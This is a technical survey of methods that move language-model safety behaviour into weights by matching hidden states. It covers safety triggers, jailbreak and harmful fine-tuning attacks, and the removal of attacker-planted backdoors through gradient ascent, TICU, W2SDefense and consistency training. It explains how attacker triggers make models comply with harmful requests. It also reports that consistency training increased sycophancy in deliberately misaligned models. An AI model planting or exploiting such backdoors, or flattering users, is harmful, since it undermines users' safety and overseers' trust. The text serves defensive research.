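Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. The first represents what the request is about, and the second measures how strongly the model tends to refuse. The model refuses when the second is above 1.5. A harmful request x gives h(x) = (3, 0.5). The same request with the safety trigger gives (3, 2.5), which becomes the target.

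The mean squared error is (0² + 2²) / 2 = 2. The cosine loss, 1 − cos, is 1 − 10.25 / (3.04 × 3.91), or about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 2. The two vectors have the same content coordinate, which is the larger one, so they point in nearly the same direction even though one leads to an answer and the other to a refusal.

| State of the model in training | Mean squared error | Cosine loss | Does it refuse? |
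|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5), the start | 2.00 | 0.14 | No |
| (3, 1.5), half the gap closed | 0.50 | 0.03 | No, it only reaches the threshold |
| (3, 2.5), the target | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (1.5, 1.25), right direction, half the length | 1.91 | 0 | No |

Halving the gap cuts the squared error by 75%, but the model still does not refuse. Training can therefore look nearly finished on the loss curve before the behaviour has changed at all, so it is better to decide when to stop by the refusal rate than by the loss. Real models have no single threshold of this kind, but the same problem arises.

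The last row shows a different fault, which only the cosine loss has. Because this loss ignores length, it can be zero for a state whose refusal coordinate is too small. It also disturbs the content slightly. From (3, 0.5), the step that lowers the cosine loss fastest takes one unit away from the content for every six it adds to refusal, whereas squared error changes only the refusal coordinate. Length matters less in most models than it does here, because they rescale their hidden states before each stage of processing. Cosine also has the practical advantage of counting every layer on the same scale. A plain average of squared errors gives the late layers the most weight, because hidden states tend to grow longer from layer to layer.

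A third option is the unsquared distance, which in the example falls from 2 to 1 when half the gap closes. Its gradient stays the same size until the states match, whereas the gradient of squared error shrinks as they get closer.

The example also shows why the target must come from a frozen copy. If training could move both states, it could bring them together at (3, 1.5). The loss would be zero, but the model would not refuse the plain request and the safety trigger would no longer work. Treating the target as a constant at each step is not enough, because the same weights compute both states. If the training program recomputes the target with the current weights, the target drifts as they change.

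### Which tokens to compare

Adding a trigger before a request shifts the request's tokens to later positions. If the trigger has 150 tokens, token 1 of the plain request corresponds to token 151 of the triggered one. The simplest way to pair matching tokens is to count from the end of each prompt.

The position of the trigger determines which tokens have different states with and without it, and so which states training can bring closer together. Attention takes in information only from earlier tokens, so a trigger before the request can change the state of every token in the request. If the trigger comes after the request, only the states of the tokens that follow it can differ, such as the formatting tokens that open the model's reply. A matching loss averaged over the request's tokens would then be zero from the start and would train nothing.

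The last token before the reply is a natural place to compare states, because the model's first word comes from it. But in the triggered run, every later word of the refusal can also draw on the trigger's tokens, so without the trigger a refusal that begins well might turn into an answer. A developer can guard against this by having the frozen copy write its refusal to x⊕t, appending the same refusal to x, and comparing the states at every token of the refusal.

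### One target for each request

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, trained a model's weights to reproduce the effect that a prompt has on its hidden states. Their method, LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), runs a frozen model on three versions of each example: the plain version x, a version x⁺ with an instruction that brings out the wanted behaviour, and a version x⁻ with the opposite instruction. To make models more honest, they used "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The target at each chosen layer is

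h₀(x) + α [ h₀(x⁺) − h₀(x⁻) ] + β v,

where v is an optional fixed vector. LoRRA trains LoRA additions in the attention weights until the plain version reaches this target. The loss is the unsquared distance, and it counts only the tokens of the response.

Stage two is the special case where x⁺ is the request with the safety trigger, x⁻ is the plain request, α = 1 and β = 0. The plain states cancel, so the target is h₀(x⊕t). A larger α puts the target beyond the triggered state. In the two-coordinate example, α = 1.5 puts the target at (3, 3.5), so a model that gets only halfway there reaches 2.0 and refuses. The drawback is that the frozen model never produced such a state, so nobody knows in advance what other effects it has.

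Zou and colleagues tested honesty on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| One fixed vector added to every input | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| A separate difference vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The separate vectors did much better than the fixed one, but the model has to recompute them each time it is used, which takes more than three times the computation. LoRRA lost about a third of their gain but added almost no computation. Keeping the other two thirds is encouraging for stage two, which also tries to move the effect of a prompt into the weights.

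A shared target is more plausible for refusal than for honesty. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that the refusal states of very different harmful prompts form a tight cluster. If a trigger shifts every request by nearly the same offset, then h₀(x) plus the mean offset m(t) is almost the same target as h₀(x⊕t), and averaging removes some noise. If the offsets vary, as they did for the invented trigger B above, then h₀(x) plus the mean offset is far from h₀(x⊕t) for most requests.

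Using a single mean state as the target for all requests would be worse than using a mean offset, because it would erase each request's content. In the two-coordinate example, training would move requests with contents 1, 3 and 5 all toward 3. The model might still refuse them, but it would have less information about what it was refusing. Computing a separate target for each request takes only one extra run of the frozen copy, so a developer has little reason to avoid it.

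### Both stages in one method

Shin, Wu and colleagues (2026) carry out both stages in *SGT*. They want to protect published weights against people who fine-tune them on harmful data, and they start with base models, which have had no chat or safety training.

In the first stage, they freeze the model's weights and train only a soft trigger, which is a single vector that they insert among the token embeddings and that corresponds to no word. They adjust this vector until the model answers malicious prompts with a fixed refusal. They also add small random noise to the vector and penalise any resulting change in the output, so that the trigger works in a neighbourhood around the vector and not just at one point.

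Stage two matches plain malicious prompts to their triggered states with squared error, averaged over all layers, and the frozen base model supplies the targets. For harmless prompts, Shin and colleagues train on correct answers and add a repulsion loss,

log( 1 + 1 / (d + ε) ),

where d is the squared distance between the model's state for a harmless prompt and the state that the trigger would give it, and ε is a tiny constant. The penalty is about 2.4 when d is 0.1, 0.22 when d is 4 and 0.01 when d is 100, so it acts only on prompts that come close to their triggered states. Unlike a retention loss on hidden states, it lets harmless prompts move anywhere else, and only the training on correct answers keeps them useful.

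They then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and give the share of responses that a separate classifier judged unsafe.

| Unsafe responses after harmful fine-tuning | 0 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 14.6% | 42.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Booster, an earlier defence | 0.2% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 43.0% |
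| Variant with a trigger made of ordinary tokens | 6.4% | 10.6% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| SGT, matching the last layer only | 0.0% | 1.6% | 19.6% | 40.2% |
| SGT, matching all layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 37.8% |

The column for 0 steps measures stage two itself, before any attack. With no trigger present, the model gives no unsafe responses. But Booster does almost as well without any trigger, so this column alone is no reason to prefer state matching. The difference appears after 100 to 300 steps of attack, and by 500 steps most of the protection is gone. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough data will get through.

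The defence also protected against requests outside its training data. When it was trained on one category of harm, such as cyberattacks, and attacked with examples from another, average harmfulness stayed between 1.00 and 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 25 jailbreak strategies (ways of wording a request to get past refusal), the defended model gave unsafe responses 8.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the undefended model and 27.3% for Booster. The defence slightly reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.4% to 74.5% when both models were tested without worked examples.

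The last two rows compare matching only the last layer with matching every layer. Training can minimize a loss on the last layer by changing weights near the end of the network, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning seem to undo such changes more easily. A loss at an earlier layer trains only the weights up to that layer, so matching every layer forces the early and middle layers to change too. The evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, and there are other ways to choose which layers to match.

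The variant with ordinary tokens, which takes its trigger design from BackdoorAlign, did much worse. Shin and colleagues argue that random tokens have no connection to what the model has already learned about safety, so training forms only a fragile link. Their soft trigger, by contrast, can only bring out states that the unchanged model can already produce. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate it from other differences between the two kinds of trigger.

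SGT therefore differs from the procedure above only in that nobody plants its trigger in the weights. Planting a phrase, as BackdoorAlign does, and matching states until a phrase is unnecessary each work separately, but they have only been published separately. It is still unclear how well state matching works on a planted phrase, and the weak result for ordinary tokens is a reason for caution.

### Refusal states without a trigger

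Two recent methods produce refusal states in a model without a trigger. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models had become less safe during their reasoning training. Adding a few demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt restored some refusal. For one model with 8 billion parameters, this cut the harmful answer rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 29% to 1%. It also cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 88% to 77%, so leaving a safety prompt in place can make a model worse at other tasks.

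They suggest that training in reasoning had masked the safety behaviour without deleting it. To test this, they removed the neurons that mattered for reasoning examples but not for safety examples, and the models became much safer. Removing 20% of neurons at random had no such effect.

SafeReAct, a method built on this finding, trains the full model to match the pruned model's internal states on harmful requests. The pruned model receives each request followed by the sentence "Remember you should not generate any harmful or misleading content", while the full model receives the request without it. Because the sentence comes after the request, only the pruning can change the states of the request's own tokens. SafeReAct needs no written refusals, which is convenient because a reasoning model's own style of refusal is hard to imitate.

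The loss has the same two terms as above, with plain distance for D and weights that change during training. At step s of S, the matching term has weight α(1 − s/2S) and the retention term has weight αs/2S, so training begins with matching alone and ends with the two terms weighted equally. The loss compares representations at every fifth layer. The retention set has about 1,000 long reasoning examples. LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 300 updates are enough.

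| | Harmful answers before | After SafeReAct | Mathematics before | After SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

The harmful answer rates here were measured on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 87% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 77% after training on the safety demonstrations. A medical model's harmful answer rate fell from 66% to 6%, while its accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. These results are the strongest direct support for stage two, because the targets are the model's own states under a safer condition and the retention loss also acts on states. They don't show that a planted trigger would supply equally good targets, because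 pruning also weakens whatever competes with refusal, and a trigger may not.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) produces refusals using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. Adding this vector to the hidden state of every token at one layer makes the model refuse all requests, including harmless ones. The steered model then acts as the teacher, and an unsteered copy, the student, learns to refuse without the vector. This method, called steered-teacher distillation, has the same aim as stage two but uses a vector in place of the trigger.

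SafeSteer compares output probabilities, however, and not hidden states. It first collects the teacher's refusals of harmless instructions and finds the 50 tokens whose probability the steering most consistently raises. The student then writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts. At every position, the loss is

Σ p_s(v) log( p_s(v) / p_t(v) ), summed over the 50 tokens v,

where p_s and p_t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Summed over the whole vocabulary, this would be the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and its minimum would be an exact copy of the teacher. Summed over 50 tokens, its minimum for each token lies at about 37% of the teacher's probability, provided that other tokens can take up the rest. So the loss draws the student toward refusing but stops short of a full copy. SafeSteer has no retention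 loss. It relies on harmful prompts and a short list of tokens to keep the change narrow.

Averaged over seven safety benchmarks, SafeSteer reduced the harmful answer rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.59% to 1.48%, and that of a smaller Qwen model from 2.87% to 0.91%. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.26% to 4.06% and from 3.75% to 3.54%, and at least one other method was safer on each. Average scores for general ability changed by less than one point on all four models. The original models already refused most harmful requests, so it is unclear how well SafeSteer would work on a model that refuses few. Li and colleagues stress that SafeSteer needs only 100 harmful samples, but that count excludes the 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions used to find the refusal direction.

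### When the trigger makes the model comply

The state-matching loss works the same way whether the trigger is a defender's or an attacker's. If the two states in the worked example are swapped, a plain harmful request gives (3, 2.5) and an attacker's trigger lowers it to (3, 0.5). The squared error is still 2 and falls just as smoothly during training, but the model now learns to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Safety Anchor* reports that one backdoored model had a harmful score of 3.2 without the trigger and 65.68 with it. Matching that model's states on plain requests to its triggered states would push the first score toward the second, making harmful answers more likely for every user, even without the trigger.

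In measurements for the pruning method DeCNIP, Li and colleagues found that an attacker's trigger moved the model's middle-layer states for harmful requests toward those for harmless instructions. This suggests that a model trained to copy the triggered states would learn to process harmful requests in general as if they were harmless. It would still pass a careless test, because the trigger would no longer change its behaviour.

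A developer is most likely to make this mistake with a phrase that someone else planted or that a scan found. To avoid it, the developer can run the frozen copy on harmful requests with and without the phrase before any training, and read the responses. This is worth doing for each request, not only on average, because GPT-3.5-Turbo under BackdoorAlign still failed to refuse 14.91% of harmful requests with the secret prompt in place. The triggered state is a bad target for those requests, so the developer should drop them from the training set.

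A model can contain both a safety trigger and an attacker's trigger. Stage two trains only on plain requests, so it doesn't guarantee safe responses to requests that contain the attacker's phrase. Shin and colleagues tested a related threat. They optimised a hostile soft trigger that made the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's", then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and that trigger together. After 100 steps, 0.2% of SGT's responses on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, were unsafe, compared with 50.8% for Booster. The attack in that test came after the defence. If a backdoor is already in the weights, the matching has to run in the opposite direction, with the triggered states trained to match the plain ones.

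## Training a model to ignore an attacker's known trigger

To train a model to ignore an attacker's trigger t, the defender swaps the two inputs in the matching loss, so that training moves the triggered state h_θ(x⊕t) toward the plain state h₀(x). Many defenders have instead used gradient ascent on poisoned examples. This is simpler and needs no target, but without one, training can replace one wrong answer with another.

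### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

Gradient ascent adjusts a model's weights to raise the loss instead of lowering it, so applying it to poisoned examples makes the attacker's output less probable. Defenders usually combine it with ordinary training on clean examples. For a classifier, they then minimise

L(θ) = E[ CE(f(x), y) ] − E[ CE(f(x⊕t), y*) ].

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, y is the correct class, and y* is the class the attacker wants. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the stated class.

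The classifier first computes a score z_k for each class k and then converts the scores into probabilities p_k. For a triggered input with the label y*, the cross-entropy has the derivatives

∂CE/∂z_y* = p_y* − 1, and ∂CE/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k.

Ascent moves each score in the direction of its derivative, so the score of the attacker's class falls and every other class's score rises in proportion to that class's current probability. These formulas don't include the correct class y, so the score of the second most probable class rises fastest, whether or not that class is correct.

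In this example, a news classifier has three topics and a backdoor that makes it label triggered texts as World. The text is a sports story, but Business has the second-highest score. Each step below adds the derivatives to the scores.

| Ascent steps | World (attacker's class) | Business | Sports (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
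| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

After ten steps the attack no longer works on this text, so its ASR is zero. But the model now classifies the story as Business, about as confidently as it had classified it as World. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) named this failure trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. They explain that the probability released by ascent tends to go mostly to one of the remaining classes. The example simplifies this by changing a single text's scores directly. In a real model all texts share the same weights, and training on clean examples also affects the result.

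Zhao, Xie and colleagues prove that with only two classes, training away from "positive" is the same as training toward "negative". The model then classifies triggered negative reviews correctly again, but the trigger may now make it label positive reviews as negative. Testing the trigger only on negative reviews would miss this, so they add it to test texts from every class and measure triggered accuracy on all of them.

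Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The clean loss can't go below zero, but the loss on poisoned examples can grow without limit, so training can keep improving the objective by damaging the model further. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) found that unconstrained ascent often fails because the data to forget and the data to retain are statistically dependent. This dependence is probably strong for backdoors, since a triggered review may differ from a plain one by two words.

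Still, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that plain ascent removed backdoors effectively from CLIP, a model that links images to captions, when the defender had examples containing the real trigger. But the method was unstable and often went too far, removing the backdoor but greatly reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), which weakens the ascent as training goes on and penalises drift in the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes training more stable by treating the attacker's outputs as answers to avoid. Both methods still train the model away from a wrong answer without specifying the right one.

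### The four terms of TICU

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU) does specify where the probability should go. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, take clean labelled texts, insert the trigger into a copy of each, and minimise

L = L_clean + 1.0 · L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · L_reg,

where, averaged over the texts,

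L_clean = CE( f(x), y )

L_pred = KL( f(x) ‖ f(x⊕t) ) + KL( f(x⊕t) ‖ f(x) )

L_rep = 1 − cos( h(x), h(x⊕t) )

L_reg = ‖θ − θ₀‖².

**L_clean** is the ordinary loss on clean texts, and it keeps the classifier accurate.

**L_pred** compares the predictions with and without the trigger. The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), changes if you swap p and q, so TICU adds KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p).

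Suppose that, without the trigger, the classifier above gives the sports story 0.90 for Sports, 0.07 for Business and 0.03 for World. L_pred is then 5.9 for the original backdoor and still 4.8 after the ten ascent steps, so TICU would penalise the shifted trigger almost as heavily as the original.

A small KL divergence also limits how much the trigger can change the model's predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, the trigger can move at most √(KL/2) of the probability between classes, which is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02. Chapagain and colleagues caution that this guarantees nothing about triggers outside the training set.

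**L_rep**, the state-matching loss, compares the directions of two hidden states taken just before the layer that computes the class scores. TICU only pulls matching pairs together, whereas methods called "contrastive" usually also push other pairs apart.

**L_reg** is the squared distance between the current weights θ and the poisoned weights θ₀ where training started. It discourages large changes to the model, including changes that would remove the backdoor.

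### What holds the clean states in place

As written, L_rep has no frozen target, so on its own it would turn the two states toward each other. The plain sports story's state would move toward those the model classifies as World, and the attacker's behaviour would begin to spread to inputs without the trigger.

L_clean mainly prevents this. If the plain state moves far enough to make Sports less probable, the loss on the correct label rises and pushes the state back. The triggered state has no such constraint, because TICU never trains on the attacker's label, so it should move more than the plain state. L_reg slows both states, but it doesn't favour either direction.

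This protection depends on the labels, which constrain only the predicted class. Many hidden states lead to "Sports", so the two states can both move during training and meet at a new point. This hardly matters in a classifier, but a chat model's answer depends on far more than one label can constrain, so a frozen target is safer there.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use such a target in a method called activation consistency training. They deal with misleading cues in prompts, such as a user's wrong opinion, and not with planted backdoors. For a prompt x and the same prompt with a cue c, their loss is

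E[ ‖ h_θ(x⊕c) − h₀(x) ‖² ],

averaged over all layers and the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts. Only the state with the cue can move. When they tried to match states at every token position, training diverged.

### Results in 45 configurations

Chapagain and colleagues tested five models. They trained all the weights of BERT (110 million parameters) and DistilBERT (66 million), and used LoRA to train versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2 with about 7 billion parameters each. The datasets were SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), HSOL (hate speech on social media) and AG News (news stories on four topics).

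Each model received one of three backdoors. BadNet inserts rare words, and AddSent inserts a fixed phrase. HiddenKiller rewrites the text to open with a subordinate clause, so its trigger is a grammatical pattern with no fixed words. To plant each backdoor, the researchers added the trigger to 10% of the training texts outside the attacker's class and changed those texts' labels. They ran every combination three times.

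The main measure is the gap in accuracy on triggered texts between the model and one retrained from scratch on clean data. This comparison is needed because HiddenKiller's rewriting makes texts harder to classify, even for a model without a backdoor. The retrained models classified only about 74% to 81% of the rewritten texts correctly.

TICU had a smaller gap than the strongest earlier method in 30 of the 45 configurations. These were 10 of the 15 configurations with rare words, 11 of the 15 with phrases and 9 of the 15 with the grammatical pattern. In 21 of the 30, the margin was under one percentage point. The strongest earlier method was RGA in 38 configurations, NPO in seven and plain gradient ascent in none.

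| Model, data and trigger | ASR, TICU | ASR, best earlier method | Triggered accuracy, TICU | Triggered accuracy, best earlier method | Triggered accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, SST-2, HiddenKiller | 20.0% | 6.0% | 79.4% | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2, SST-2, AddSent | 6.4% | 3.3% | 93.7% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| BERT, HSOL, HiddenKiller | 47.6% | 45.1% | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2, AG News, HiddenKiller | 28.7% | 18.8% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
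| Mistral, AG News, HiddenKiller | 69.1% | 68.6% | 46.8% | 45.9% | 78.5% |

The top row is TICU's best result, with a gap of 0.36 points compared with 12.10 for NPO. NPO has a much better ASR. However, about half of the SST-2 test reviews belong to the attacker's class, and the two measures together show that NPO misclassified about 60% of those reviews when they carried the trigger, compared with about 21% for TICU. Such errors are the two-class form of trigger shifting. NPO's 12-point gap is a rough figure because its triggered accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

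Both methods failed in the bottom row. TICU left the attack working on 69% of texts, and its triggered accuracy was 31.70 points below the retrained model's. The row still counts as one of the 30 wins because RGA's gap was larger, at 32.58 points.

TICU had the lower attack success rate (ASR) in fewer than half of the configurations, and in only one of the 15 with HiddenKiller. Some of the high ASRs with HiddenKiller probably have little to do with the backdoor. On HSOL, BERT still had an ASR of 48% after TICU, but its accuracy on triggered text was almost the same as the retrained model's. HiddenKiller's rewriting may itself hide the hate speech.

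The gap is also flawed because it is an absolute difference, which penalises a model for being more accurate than the retrained one. For Llama-2 on AG News with rare-word triggers, accuracy on triggered texts was 90.4% for TICU, 89.9% for NPO and 89.7% for the retrained model. TICU's larger gap makes it score worse than NPO, although it classified more triggered texts correctly.

### How much the hidden-state term contributes

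Chapagain and colleagues dropped the terms one at a time to find out which ones matter. Dropping L_pred raised ASR in every configuration they tested. Dropping L_rep also made backdoor removal less effective, but generally by less. Dropping L_reg weakened it the most, raising ASR from 9% to 41% for Qwen2 on AG News with rare words and from 48% to 90% for BERT on HSOL with HiddenKiller.

The result for L_reg is odd, because a penalty that keeps the weights close to the poisoned model ought to protect the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents trigger shifting, but they report only ASR for this experiment. ASR counts outputs in the attacker's original class, so an ASR of 90% means the original backdoor still works. One possible explanation is that the penalty partly makes up for the lack of a frozen target, which leaves both states in each pair free to move. Running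 TICU with a frozen target and no penalty would test this.

The small effect of L_rep is only weak evidence against state matching in general. L_rep has a tenth of L_pred's weight, and since 1 − cos can't exceed 2, it never adds more than 0.2 to the total loss, while L_pred starts at 5.9 in the sports example. The two terms also overlap, because L_rep compares last hidden states and the model computes its class scores almost directly from those. Once the predictions match, L_rep has little left to correct. Matching states at earlier layers, which TICU doesn't do, might contribute more.

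TICU mainly matches outputs, with some matching of hidden states added. Its results show that pairing triggered and plain inputs works well for classifiers, but they provide much less evidence about whether the pairing has to happen in the hidden states.

### A small clean teacher in place of the trigger

In another defence, the hidden states did most of the work. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, describe W2SDefense, which trains a large poisoned model to imitate a small clean one. It never uses the trigger. The method has three steps:

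1. Download a small trusted model, such as BERT, and fine-tune all of its weights on clean data for the task.
2. Add a linear layer that converts its hidden states to the length of the large model's.
3. Train LoRA additions in the large model on the same clean data, with a loss that combines the correct labels, the teacher's output probabilities and the squared distance between the two models' final hidden states.

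The defender therefore needs access to the large model's weights, clean labelled data for the task, and a teacher that has no backdoor and is good enough at the task. BERT can classify film reviews about as well as a much larger model, but it could not supply useful hidden states for a general assistant.

On SST-2 with a rare-word trigger, Llama-3-8B still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% after ordinary LoRA training on clean data. W2SDefense reduced it to 2.2%, and clean accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%. Syntactic triggers were again harder to remove. On AG News, W2SDefense left an ASR of 37.6% for Llama-3-8B and 46.8% for Vicuna-7B.

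Zhao, Wu and colleagues also trained with parts of the loss removed, this time using the phrase "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger.

| ASR after training with | Llama-3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and the teacher's outputs | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and the teacher's hidden states | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

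The output term mattered more in TICU, whereas in W2SDefense it did little on its own, probably because the two methods train on different data. W2SDefense trains only on clean inputs, which the poisoned model already answers correctly, so copying the teacher's outputs hardly changes it. Copying the teacher's hidden states changes it much more, because two separately trained models arrange their hidden states differently. TICU trains on triggered inputs, for which the model's outputs are wrong and can be corrected directly.

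A defender who knows the trigger can therefore get most of the benefit from matching outputs. State matching seems more useful when the training data contains no triggered inputs. W2SDefense is an imperfect test of state matching because it copies another model's states instead of the poisoned model's. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also measured only clean accuracy and ASR, so some of the remaining errors on triggered inputs could be trigger shifting.

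### Where the defender gets the trigger

A defender who has recovered the trigger's words with a scan may also need to know the rule for inserting them into a prompt. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows both for their weight-editing method, so that the defender can add the trigger to any prompt and watch what the model does.

Chapagain and colleagues instead estimate the trigger from poisoned training data, using an existing detection method called CUBE, which groups the training texts by their hidden states. Poisoned texts tend to form small, tight clusters apart from the rest because they share the trigger. The defender then looks for what the suspicious texts have in common. For rare-word triggers, the defender looks for words that are frequent in these texts and rare elsewhere. For phrase triggers, it is the most frequent four-word sequence, and for HiddenKiller, the sentence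 pattern. TICU inserts the estimated trigger into clean texts.

This requires the poisoned data, and the estimate can go wrong in several ways:

- **It can be incomplete.** A model trained to ignore part of a phrase may still respond to all of it.
- **It can include ordinary language.** If the suspicious cluster contains many honest bad reviews, the search may return "waste of time". TICU would then train the model to ignore a phrase that does say something about the film.
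- **It can be a different trigger that happens to work.** *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a test of this in image classifiers. Training on artificially generated triggers with the correct labels left ASR above 95% for three attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

TICU may have failed on Mistral with AG News because CUBE missed the sentence pattern, or because TICU could not remove a backdoor that CUBE had identified correctly. These problems would need different fixes, but it is unclear which one occurred. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately CUBE found the poisoned texts, or run TICU with the actual poisoned texts.

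### From class labels to written answers

TICU was tested only on classification tasks with at most four possible answers. Its loss could be applied at each word of a written reply, but nobody has published a test of that. W2SDefense was tested on two text-generation tasks, in which the attacker's output was a fixed sentence or the number 0. It reduced ASR from 95.6% to 0.2% on summaries of radiology reports and from 90.1% to 3.1% on mathematics problems. These results don't show how the method would handle a backdoor that changes a model's tone or judgement.

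There is better evidence for matching outputs in open-ended text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a trigger that developers can create by accident. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in general. To prevent this, some developers use inoculation prompting, in which they fine-tune the model with a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the two. The model then behaves well without the prompt, but the prompt can bring the bad behaviour back.

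Gautam and colleagues collected the model's own answers without the prompt and trained it to give the same answers with the prompt. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misaligned answers fell to near zero when the prompt was restored. Paraphrases of the prompt also became less effective. The developers wrote this trigger and so know it exactly, which makes this about the most favourable case. Gautam and colleagues did not test a version that matched hidden states.

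*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy of the poisoned model receives the plain prompt, and a second copy is trained to match its predictions whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. The method needs no labels or clean reference model, and it doesn't compare hidden states.

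Irpan and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching directly, on jailbreak wording added to harmful requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model.

| What training matched | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Matching outputs stopped far more jailbreaks but caused more refusals of harmless requests. Adding the hidden-state loss changed almost nothing, perhaps because its weight was so small that the output loss dominated. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). A model can stop reacting to a cue without its hidden states coming to match. In a smaller model, training on outputs reduced sycophancy while the hidden states with and without the cue moved further apart.

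Another of their experiments suggests a limit to how well matching states on the prompt alone can work. They copied the plain prompt's states into a small model at every layer and every prompt token, as if the matching loss had reached zero. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Some of the remaining cases may be ordinary factual errors. In others, the model could still draw on the misleading text while writing its reply, since the copying stopped where the reply began. The same can happen with an attacker's trigger, which is another reason to match states over the reply as well.

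All of these methods train the model to behave as it does without the trigger, so they preserve any faults in that behaviour. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model already handled safely when the cue was absent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but usually increased sycophancy. Checking the targets before training is therefore also important when training a model to ignore a trigger, especially if the attacker controlled the rest of the model's training.

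## Unknown triggers: searching for a substitute in the hidden states

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't construct x⊕t, so the losses in the previous section can't be computed. Since 2024, defenders have commonly searched for a substitute trigger, a change to the hidden states that makes the model misbehave, and then trained the model to behave well despite it. If the substitute affects the model in roughly the way the real trigger does, this training should weaken the real trigger too.

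As an optimisation problem, this is

min over θ of E_x [ max over δ in Δ of L( f_θ(x, δ), y ) ] + λ · R(θ).

Here f_θ(x, δ) is the model's output for x with a perturbation δ added to its hidden states, and y is the answer the model should give. L is high when the model gives y a low probability, Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, and R is a retention loss. The inner search looks for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer update adjusts the weights to withstand it. Most of these methods alternate between the two because each weight update can change which perturbation is worst.

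In principle, the loss with the real trigger can't exceed the loss the training has already reduced, provided that Δ contains the trigger's effect and the search always finds the worst perturbation in Δ. Both conditions are hard to meet. The search follows gradients, so it can settle on a perturbation that is far from the worst. A vector added at one layer can't reproduce everything a trigger does, because later layers can still draw on the trigger's own tokens.

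Searching over text would avoid the second problem, but it is much harder. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token strings, and because tokens are discrete, the search can't follow the gradient in small steps as it can with hidden states.

Most of these methods perturb the hidden states and correct the output instead of matching states, because L usually scores the text that the model generates.

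### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

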